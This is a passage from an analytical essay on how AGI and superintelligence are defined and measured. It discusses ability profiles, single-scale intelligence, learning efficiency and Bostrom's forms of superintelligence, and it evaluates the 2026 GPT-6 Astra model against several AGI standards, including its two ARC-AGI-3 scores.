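A system can suffer a serious loss with little change in either measure. If the system in Reynolds's illustrative profile lost only its memory storage, the profile index would still be 0.95, well above the 0.85 that Reynolds treats as robust, and the average would fall by only 6%. Storage was already the weakest ability, so losing it hardly changes the order of strengths and weaknesses.

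The durable-learning index is supposed to catch such cases, but its formula doesn't subtract what the system knew before the lesson. Suppose a model answers 45% of the questions correctly before the lesson, 90% just after it and 45% a day later. The model has retained nothing from the lesson, but its score for that day is 0.5. An evaluator could fix this by measuring only the improvement over the model's results before the lesson.

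### What holds an AI's abilities together?

A homeostatic mechanism has to counteract disturbances, as the human body does when it shivers or sweats to keep its temperature steady. The fact that a trained language model uses one network for everything does not show that it has the required mechanism. In most such models, the network's weights, or internal values, stay fixed after training. The model's abilities therefore stay the same without anything counteracting disturbances, just as a stone keeps its shape.

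One of Reynolds's predictions looks likely to fail for models with fixed weights. Reynolds expects that, after a three-day delay, models with poor durable learning will decline more on unfamiliar reasoning problems than models that retain what they learn. But a model with fixed weights does not change over three days, so if it starts a fresh session each time and gets equally unfamiliar problems, nothing in it could cause a decline. Reynolds accepts that if the prediction fails, the theory is wrong about how reasoning depends on memory.

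Checking and correcting answers is a better candidate because it counteracts a disturbance. Replacing a weak ability with a stronger one does too, as when a model that makes arithmetic mistakes writes a short program to do the calculation. But the program runs on software outside the model, so we have to decide what counts as part of the system.

Reynolds answers by distinguishing compensation, where a tool extends an ability, from contortion, where it replaces a missing one. Suppose two systems both score 80% on retrieving information, and an evaluator first restricts their memory aids and then removes them. The first system's score falls to 70% and then 65%, so its aids count as compensation. The second's falls to 45% and then 20%, so its aids count as contortion. Roughly, Reynolds treats a loss of less than 20 percentage points at each step as consistent with compensation and a loss of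 more than 30 as a sign of contortion, which leaves losses between 20 and 30 unclassified.

This test helps predict what will happen if a database goes offline, but it is a doubtful way to decide what belongs to the system. Damage to the hippocampus, a small part of the brain, can leave a person unable to form lasting memories of events, but nobody infers that the person's earlier memory was fake. The hippocampus counts as part of the person even though memory depends on it, so dependence alone cannot show that an AI's memory store is external to the system. It seems more reasonable to ask whether the store is always connected and whether the system controls what is saved and looked up. A permanent memory would then count as part of the system, while a file that a user pastes in each morning would not.

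Developers may be the most effective mechanism for keeping abilities together. They test each new model on many abilities and fix whatever has got worse, because customers want all of those abilities together. Reynolds assesses each model separately and treats influences on the whole population as background, but Boyd's theory permits external mechanisms. So abilities could form a real cluster even in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where they improve separately. That cluster would support predictions about commercial models, but only about abilities that somebody has a reason to maintain.

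### The argument against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that AI systems and people all have a place on one scale of general intelligence. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
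2. The possible goals and environments are countless.
3. Every way of classifying and weighting them is arbitrary.
4. Therefore no non-arbitrary single scale of general intelligence exists.

The opening definition describes intelligence by its results, which could vary endlessly and still have a single underlying cause. Heat melts ice, expands metal and cooks eggs, and no neutral formula weights these effects against one another, but physicists trace them all to the motion of particles. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that intelligence has any such unity. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that people are predisposed to particular mental operations and have no all-purpose mechanism. In their own example, making out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex visual processing, but it isn't clear that this belongs to the same ability as solving word puzzles. Leaving vision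 out of intelligence, however, would exclude a large part of human thought.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that their definition covers learning as well as performance, because it doesn't require success on the first attempt. They add that accumulated skill and flexible problem-solving are different capacities, with no neutral way to weigh one against the other. This is plausible, since Chollet's measure of learning efficiency and a measure of performance can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

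Countless tasks may depend on only a few abilities. A child who learns one method of addition can solve any of infinitely many problems, given enough time and paper. We need experiments to find out how many separate abilities underlie a large set of tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly concede this when they write that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations between its dimensions are weak. Those correlations are mostly strong on AI benchmarks, but benchmarks cover a tiny part of the possible range of tasks, and people choose them for human purposes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that humans would fail at nearly all their goals in the deep sea or interstellar space, and cannot detect electric fields in water as some animals do.

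The premise about weighting is the best supported. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a careful model that assigns a system an intelligence of 3.56. Another model, about equally plausible, will always give a very different figure. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid this by weighting environments by simplicity, but their ranking still depends on the choice of reference machine. In proposals that refer to human tasks, the weights tend to reflect what somebody values. *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, finds that definitions of AGI embody a wide range of incompatible values.

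But a weighting that isn't neutral need not be arbitrary. Statisticians measure inflation by weighting prices according to what households buy. A different basket of goods would give a different figure, but the usual figure is informative because people know what it is for. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this, since they say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. Their argument rules out a scale that serves no particular purpose, but not one that serves the purposes of an employer or a regulator.

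Many comparisons also hold without a unique scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". When nearly all reasonable weightings give the same ranking, that ranking isn't arbitrary. The argument therefore counts against precise scores and close rankings, but only weakly against rough comparisons between very unequal systems. It doesn't refute the cluster view either, because a system can belong to a cluster without having a position on a scale.

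Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They also argue that a bizarre mistake on an easy question doesn't show that a machine lacks general intelligence, since people fall for optical illusions, and that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that the machine has it. Anyone who draws either conclusion is assuming that machine abilities go together the way human ones do.

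### Speed of learning as a replacement

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, want to give up "AGI" for a different reason: humans are not general either (*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). One of their examples is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. He is good at chess compared with other people, but ordinary computers play far better, and writing a program that beats him is no longer difficult. The paper argues that people think of themselves as general because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do.

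Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but Hassabis needs only the weaker claim that humans can learn an unusually wide range of subjects, which Goldfeder and colleagues accept.

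Their replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. They require a good definition to describe something feasible, be consistent, and permit measurement, and they argue that existing definitions of AGI fail at least one of these conditions. Their list of failures includes OpenAI's definition twice, with a different fault each time and the wrong source once.

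Goldfeder and colleagues support specialization by citing the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no single learning method works best on every problem. But most of the problems the theorem covers have no pattern to learn, so it doesn't rule out one method doing very well on the many problems that do. They also argue that a system with limited energy will do worse if it spreads its effort over more tasks. This holds when the tasks compete, but as they acknowledge, learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, as it did for early language models. They also point out that some large models direct each query to a specialized part of the network. But a system made of specialized parts can still be general, just as a hospital full of specialists can treat most diseases.

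Speed of adaptation is worth measuring, especially for work that keeps changing, but as a replacement for AGI it has most of the same problems. "Any task humans can do" is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave open which other tasks count as useful, so somebody still has to choose. A system might also learn board games faster than people and languages more slowly. Combining those speeds into one number requires weighting the tasks, just as it does for performance.

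### Phlogiston, conflicting abilities and word processors

Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists because abilities conflict with one another, but conflicting abilities can still form a cluster. Her example of young children, who learn flexibly but plan badly, may even fit the cluster view quite well, since children become better planners as they grow up and can still learn. To refute the cluster view, she would have to show that the conflicts are strong enough to stop the abilities from occurring together, and in human test scores they generally are not.

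The philosopher Shannon Vallor goes further in a 2025 post quoted in *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*. She compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning objects gave off. Chemists abandoned phlogiston when oxygen explained burning better. Vallor holds that a richer scientific account can likewise explain anything that general intelligence was used to explain. That account treats intelligence as a range of capabilities that can be present in different combinations.

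The phlogiston theory held that burning releases a substance, and it failed partly because some metals gain weight when they burn. No comparable finding has contradicted the idea of general intelligence. The proposed replacement, a list of capabilities, is also incomplete. It describes what humans can do but doesn't explain why one species acquired so many capabilities that its ancestors never needed. An account of shared mental processes or cumulative culture might explain this. If it did so without mentioning general intelligence, Vallor's comparison with phlogiston would be apt.

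*AGI Is an Economic Term* agrees with Vallor about the science but defends the term as the name of a possible product. People know what a word processor is without thinking that word processing is a single natural ability, and word processors transformed office work without taking over everything that secretaries did. AGI could similarly be a technology that covers enough intellectual tasks for employers to stop hiring people to do them. This definition avoids the philosophical objections because it doesn't require the tasks to have a common nature, but it also gives up the predictions that a natural kind would allow. For example, a buyer who knows that a program is a word processor knows what it is for, but can't infer whether it can also edit photographs.

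### What a vague term can still do

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to "the Bay Area" as a driving destination. The name is precise enough for someone setting out from far away, but not for choosing where to park. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* makes the same point with a holiday in New York. At first the travelers need only a general direction, but as they get closer they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, then which theater and which seats. The essay concludes that arguments about whether AGI has arrived are a sign that it is near.

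That inference is weak, because people also argue about the meaning of terms that have nothing to do with distance, such as "art". But the comparison does answer the complaint that a term without a sharp definition is useless. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, argues in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* that this answer used to hold but no longer does. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when AI systems could each do one thing, such as filtering spam, every version of AGI lay in roughly the same direction. Today's best systems satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others, so two people who use the word may mean quite different things.

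Uneven progress makes this worse because AI could meet the different definitions of AGI years apart. Toner argues that if AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met them all at about the same time. The comparison with travel works only if every possible destination is in the same region, which is less likely the less closely AI abilities are linked.

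Toner would replace "AGI" with specific milestones, such as AI that fully automates AI research, adapts as well as people do, or can maintain its own energy and chip supply without human help. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* also recommends several specific goals instead of one. Toner still finds "superintelligence" useful for referring to systems far beyond today's, because it is farther away than AGI. A commenter on a repost of *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* disagrees and thinks superintelligence is not far off either in some domains.

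Some claims about an intelligence explosion need a more precise concept of intelligence than others. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) maintains that the idea of an intelligence explosion only requires intelligence to exist "in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist". This seems right for the basic claim that more capable machines could help build even more capable ones. But a forecast that intelligence will double every year needs a unit for measuring it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially if it has no linear ordering. A forecaster can instead measure something else, such as the speed of AI research, but then has to argue that faster research will improve the particular abilities at issue.

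## One AI model judged by several definitions of AGI

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model that can also operate a computer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch briefing that people might later see the model as the arrival of AGI, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

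The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Greg Brockman named a definition or a test. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it gives that definition as systems generally smarter than humans, which is not the charter's wording. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before Astra's launch, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and said he expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross most people's threshold for it.

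Huang did define AGI in March, when he first said that year that it existed. R&D World describes his definition as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Huang said 100,000 such agents had zero chance of building Nvidia. Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang's September post did not mention the billion-dollar standard.

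Developers have released newer models since. OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Astra's results don't show whether any later model is AGI, though a later model that did at least as well on every test would have at least as strong a claim to be AGI.

### Astra against five standards

The AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, published its comparison a week after the launch. The society says there is no generally accepted test for AGI, and compares Astra with a long list of proposals, starting with Turing's. The evidence is indirect for Turing's test and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must produce something its designers cannot explain, because it comes from earlier GPT models. For some other proposed abilities, the comparison has no direct results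 from Astra.

The table sets out what the published results imply for five standards.

| Definition | Evidence on Astra | Verdict | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level breadth: at least as good as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | High scores in mathematics, science, programming and computer use | Plausible but not shown | How skilled adults would score on the same tasks, and how Astra does on tasks outside the benchmarks |
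| Learning efficiency: acquires any skill a human can, as efficiently | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in unfamiliar games | Met in these games, if the software keeps the model's reasoning | Whether it learns other skills as efficiently |
| Economically valuable work: outperforms people at most of it | 59.3% on office tasks, 41.4% on business workflows | Not shown | How people would score, and how much of the economy's work the tests represent |
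| Ability checklist: full marks in all ten domains | No score for the whole list as of August 2026, before Astra's release | Not shown; no, if memory storage still scores zero | The score in every domain |
| Learning that lasts after deployment | Written notes and a searchable record of earlier work | No, if the model itself must change; open, if notes count | How much it retains of a new skill after days or weeks |

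The evidence that Astra has broad abilities is impressive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% on a set of research-level mathematics problems and 96% on graduate-level science questions. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, improving on the previous best bound of 240. But the two test scores are the share of questions Astra answered correctly, not its percentile among skilled adults. Finding that percentile would require testing such adults on a representative sample of cognitive tasks, which nobody has done.

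Critics often use a stricter standard. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and that he was confident it would fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old. One such failure would show that Astra does not match all human abilities, but it could still match most of them. The economist Basil Halperin, who also denies that AGI has arrived, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move some old playlists from one music service to another. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Because this was a different model, the episode is not evidence about Astra.

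Astra also did not stand out on every broad measure. In OpenAI's own table, it scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.9, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. If Astra's score on this index qualified it as AGI, Claude Fable 5.1 would qualify too.

Astra scored 41.4% on business workflows, more than double its predecessor's 18.1%. On a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. This is fast progress, but OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people, and these figures include no human score. Outside results are less favorable. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor's position in Artificial Analysis's test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches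 GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing at launch.

Halperin would look for signs of AGI in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Each extra percentage point of expected growth should raise real rates by roughly one point, so if investors expected AI to bring growth of 10%, real rates would be near 10%. Astra's release hardly moved real rates. This is evidence about what investors expect AI to do to the economy, and only indirect evidence about what Astra can do.

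Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They regard success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard concrete, but hardly any well-educated adult could write that screenplay. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. Marcus also helped Hendrycks and colleagues write their checklist definition, so he has supported two standards, and a model could meet one without meeting the other.

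### Why Astra has two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 provides the most direct evidence about learning. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, says that Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

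A player that needs fewer actions has learned from less experience of the game, which counts in its favor on Chollet's measure. But the action count doesn't account for what Astra already knew from training. Chollet would subtract this knowledge, and outsiders cannot tell how much it helped.

Astra achieved this efficiency under one of two test procedures. During a game, the test software sends the model a series of requests, and the model reasons before answering each one. The standard software does not carry this hidden reasoning over to the next request, but it lets the model keep notes. One of Astra's notes, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the player's position, that the player was carrying nothing, and the direction the player faced. The other software, called a provider adapter, preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it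 gets too long. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with the adapter.

Scores also depended on how much reasoning testers allowed. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard software, but never fell below 96.7% with the adapter. Live Science reports that an advance draft of OpenAI's announcement gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the published page gave 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers attributed OpenAI's shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the best score. Both figures appear in ARC Prize's results at different reasoning settings, and OpenAI states that it reports the highest score from any setting.

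With the standard software, Astra is like a chess player who forgets every thought after each move and has only a card of notes. Such a player would lose games they could otherwise win, mostly because they hadn't written down the right things, so the lower score doesn't mean that Astra can solve only 62.7% of what the higher score suggests. The human volunteers in ARC Prize's study kept their memories, so the adapter is closer to the conditions under which people played. The standard software is better for comparing models from different companies, because it doesn't use features that one company designed for its own model.

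ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software. This requires more of the machine than of the volunteers, but the skill it tests is useful. The gap between the scores suggests that Astra can work out the games but often fails to record what it will need later, which would hinder it in any long job that depends on notes.

Even the higher score does not show that the model is AGI, and ARC Prize does not claim it does. By ARC Prize's definition, an AGI must be able to learn any skill a human can, but these games have fixed rules and definite goals.

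### The model, or the model with its tools and memory

In a further experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. Astra built tools for each game, including a maze solver that it later extended to handle guards and moving patrols. The volunteers had no such help, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Tools that a model writes for itself are still partly evidence about the model, unlike work done by another model. Within days of the launch, OpenAI also announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased and more capable model found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society points out that Astra can't necessarily do alone what several systems did together. It is reasonable to ask whether OpenAI's models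 together amount to AGI, but Huang was answering a different question.

Memory is the hardest case. Brockman told Stratechery that the important thing is whether a system learns and adapts to its user, and that whether its memory is in the model's weights or in a "scratchpad" of notes is a detail. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier ones, though this feature was experimental at launch. Hendrycks and colleagues might count such notes as a contortion rather than memory and give Astra no marks for memory storage, which alone would rule it out as AGI on their checklist.

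Brockman's position is reasonable for an employer, who gets the whole product and doesn't care where its memories are stored. But lasting learning then has to be tested, because notes can preserve a customer's address perfectly and still fail to preserve a skill, much as a page of instructions does not make someone a good driver. A delayed retest like the one Reynolds proposes, with new cases each time, could show whether Astra had kept a skill, but the published results do not include one.

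### The argument that AGI was already here

Seven months before Astra, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that AGI already existed. They started from a common definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and rejected four requirements that people often add.

Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, universality, human-likeness or superintelligence, and that requiring any of these would demand more of machines than of people. AI systems make things up, but humans also have false memories and state them confidently. Requiring universality would exclude every human being, since no one can perform every cognitive task. Human-likeness is unnecessary because people would call an alien intelligent if it answered their questions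 well by radio, whatever its body or brain was like. Superintelligence is unnecessary because ordinary people have general intelligence without exceeding human ability.

Chen and colleagues also think we should judge machines by the kind of evidence we accept from people, whose brains we don't examine. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that leading language models had already reached the expert tier, which is more than we require of people before crediting them with general intelligence.

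They also reject autonomy as a requirement. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. To the objection that models need far more data than children, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. The two do play equally well, but anyone who agrees with Chollet will think the faster learner showed more intelligence.

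If Chen and colleagues are right, Astra did not begin the AGI era, because earlier models had already qualified.

### Replies to the *Nature* argument

Several replies accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the subject. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". In the comments at Daily Nous, Daniel Story notes that they define AGI by comparison with human tasks but dismiss a requirement for physical skill as biased toward humans. He sees a tension here, because controlling one's movements is arguably one of those tasks. Chen and colleagues could answer that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions, but then they need to say how many. Will Conner, in the same discussion, thinks the alien and the oracle show at most that something can be intelligent, not that it is generally intelligent. He suggests that general intelligence might require forming new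 goals in new situations.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's reply in *Nature*, argues that benchmark scores are poor evidence of flexibility, because tests isolate narrow skills and developers train for them. It also argues that different processes can produce the same behavior. In one experiment, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts.

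The experiment is good evidence that agreement in ordinary cases may not carry over to difficult ones. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' historical argument is weaker. They cite Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of AGI, but Legg and Hutter's definition depends only on results. Some of the evidence is also out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues doubted that models could cope with novelty, but Astra has since learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people who completed them. That result has less bearing on their concerns about reliability and lasting goals.

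Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes. Engineers know that language models work by statistically optimized prediction of the next piece of text, and Vannacci thinks this explains their behavior without mentioning intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require behavior that the known mechanism could not fully explain. This standard is impossible to meet. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behavior by the firing of neurons, people would fail it too, but nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent.

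The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the point at Daily Nous. A huge table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so he argues that behavior is only evidence of intelligence, and that the strength of this evidence depends on what else we know. We can normally recognize fruit in a grocery store at a glance, but a glance is no longer enough if we learn that many people have been working hard to make convincing imitations.

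Maudlin's argument refutes a definition of intelligence as behavior alone. It doesn't show that machines lack intelligence, because evidence can also rule out rival explanations. Success in new games counts against the explanation that a model has stored the answers, though more successes will not help much if the worry is that it gets its answers in the wrong way. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim of Chen and colleagues to functionalism, a theory of mind that has influenced thinking about AI since Turing. Someone who rejects functionalism can accept every test result and still reject that claim.

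### Judging claims about a contested concept

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes a procedure for such disputes. It starts from Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept but doesn't require "AGI" to meet all his conditions. One condition is that the rival parties agree on an example of the concept. Humans are the obvious candidate, and Chen and colleagues call them paradigm cases, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are general at all. The procedure relies only on Gallie's prediction that better evidence about machines will not end the argument by itself.

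The procedure scores how fit each definition is for public decisions, using five criteria. A separate audit examines who wrote the definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. The paper tests the procedure on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on performance supported the claim; those based on levels of capability, human psychological testing and efficient learning did not. The economic definition gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing labor, and the view that "AGI" is not a useful category ruled out a verdict either way.

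One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so other people might reach different results. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025. On efficient learning, the paper cites a best competition score of 24% on ARC puzzles that people find easy. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2, the version in use at that time, though not under the competition's conditions. The evidence about learning would therefore need reassessing, even if the definition stayed the same.

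The audit is useful for judging the September claims. Nvidia supplied the chips that trained Astra and, according to The Next Web, invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, so Huang stood to gain if people believed him. Marcus has an interest too, since his ten tasks are the terms of a bet. Both interests are reasons to want someone else to choose the test and judge the result, though neither makes a claim false.

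Even if everyone adopted ARC Prize's definition, they would still have to agree on whether the test software may preserve a model's reasoning, how much reasoning to allow, and which people to use for comparison. They can settle these points in advance. They would also disagree about whether knowledge from training should count against a system's efficiency. The answer depends on why they care about efficiency. They could still disagree about facts, such as whether a model that learns unfamiliar games faster than people would also learn an unfamiliar job faster. Giving the model and people the same new job, with the same instructions and practice time, would test this.

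## What superintelligence adds to AGI

Astra is far ahead of most people in some abilities and weak in others, and definitions of AGI differ in how they weigh this mix. There would be much less dispute about a machine that was far ahead in everything. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) requires a superintelligent system to greatly exceed people's cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest".

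This definition, like Bostrom's from 1998, concerns only performance, and whether a superintelligence must have goals is a separate question. The phrase "virtually all domains" excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, no matter how far they surpass people at their specific tasks. The definition doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform, or in what way.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

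Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. The simplest example is a computer simulation of a human brain running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's estimate that at 10,000 times human speed, such a mind could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The outside world would seem almost frozen to it. Bostrom imagines it watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours, though a one-meter fall takes about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like only an hour and a quarter.

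A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, its overall performance in many very general domains must vastly outstrip that of "any current cognitive system", so it must be compared with existing organizations as well as individuals. This is sensible because humanity as a whole already achieves far more than any one person, and a comparison with individuals alone might make the present world a superintelligence. In 1998 Bostrom avoided that result by ruling that companies and the scientific community are not intellects. The later definition lets a collective qualify, but only if it vastly outperforms existing collectives.

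A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, in the words of EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". It could do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do work that chimpanzees cannot. This is the vaguest form of superintelligence because, as *Superintelligence 5* points out, it isn't obvious how to multiply quality by ten, while ten times the speed has a clear meaning.

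### Better than one expert, an organization or all of humanity

*From AGI to ASI*, by a group at Google DeepMind that includes Legg and Hutter, sets the threshold for artificial superintelligence (ASI) at the level of a large organization. Other writers have set it lower or higher.

| Standard | What the system has to match or exceed |
|---|---|
| AGI in *From AGI to ASI* | The median person, on most cognitive tasks |
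| "Superhuman" in Morris and colleagues' grid | Every individual person |
| ASI in *From AGI to ASI* | Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem |
| Bostrom's "strong superintelligence" | The combined intellectual capability of humanity |
| Universal AI, the theoretical limit | Every other agent, on average across all computable environments |

The experts in the third row are limited to technology available in 2010. Without this limit, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and giving it the task. An ASI must also finish in a tenth of the experts' time or less. *From AGI to ASI* considers a stricter test, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of people to it makes no difference to its performance, but rejects it partly because people would still have to put the system to use.

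A machine can meet one of these standards but not another. A system might surpass every individual chemist, physician and statistician, yet develop medicines more slowly than a drug company with 50,000 employees. Someone who predicts superintelligence by a certain year should therefore specify which standard they mean.

Even the highest standard falls well short of omnipotence. For example, no ASI will play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching more possible games than any computer could.

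*From AGI to ASI* treats AGI and ASI as regions of one continuum, which the Legg-Hutter score would measure if anyone could compute it. On this view they differ in degree and need no exact boundary between them. However, definitions of AGI and superintelligence differ in how much they have to specify.

### Why the higher bar is easier to define

Suppose there are only two abilities. A person scores 3 in both, and a machine scores 4 in the first and 2 in the second. If the first ability has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the person's total is 3 and the machine's is 2 + 2w, so the machine is ahead if w is more than a half and behind if it is less. Nobody can say whether the machine has reached human level overall without choosing weights, which is the usual difficulty with defining AGI.

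A system that scores (9, 9) has a total of 9 whatever the weights are. It dominates the other two, meaning it does at least as well in every ability and better in some, so it ranks higher under any positive weights. People who disagree about how much mathematics should count relative to memory can still agree that this system is ahead. The comparison holds even if every weighting is arbitrary, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue. They also expect people to keep outperforming machines at some things as long as the two are built differently. If they are right, a system that dominates people may never exist, though we can still define one.

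Bostrom's "virtually all" permits exceptions, which brings back some of the difficulty. Suppose a system scores 9 in nineteen domains and 2 in the twentieth, while a person scores 3 in all of them. The person has a higher weighted average only if the twentieth domain has more than six-sevenths of the total weight, so one exception is unlikely to change the ranking. The exception could still matter a great deal in practice, for instance if the twentieth domain is learning from experience. The number of exceptions also depends on how the domains are divided. Splitting the weak domain into ten kinds of learning would turn one exception in twenty into ten in twenty-nine.

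"Domains of interest" doesn't specify whose interests count. The 1998 definition named scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, but there is no agreed way to score wisdom. There is none for art either, and *From AGI to ASI* observes that the value of art depends on audiences, critics and institutions. "Greatly" also needs interpretation. A system that scored (3.1, 3.1) would dominate the person in the example without being a superintelligence. In some domains, such as tic-tac-toe, no system could greatly exceed a person, because a careful adult already never loses.

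Superintelligence may be easier to define than AGI, but it is harder to test for. No evaluator can put 20,000 experts on a problem for ten years to get a baseline. Ordinary tasks would not reveal an ASI, and most existing tests stop being informative at about human-expert level. Having systems compete with one another, as chess programs do, shows only which is better at the game.

### 10,000 copies at 20 times human speed

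A developer with one human-level AI can copy it, along with everything it has learned. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued, a developer who can run one copy today could run 10,000 in four years.

If each of those copies is as good as a human expert and works 20 times as fast, together they do 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 person-years of work a year. That is as much as 20,000 experts do in ten years, so in quantity of work the copies would reach the bar for ASI in a tenth of the time.

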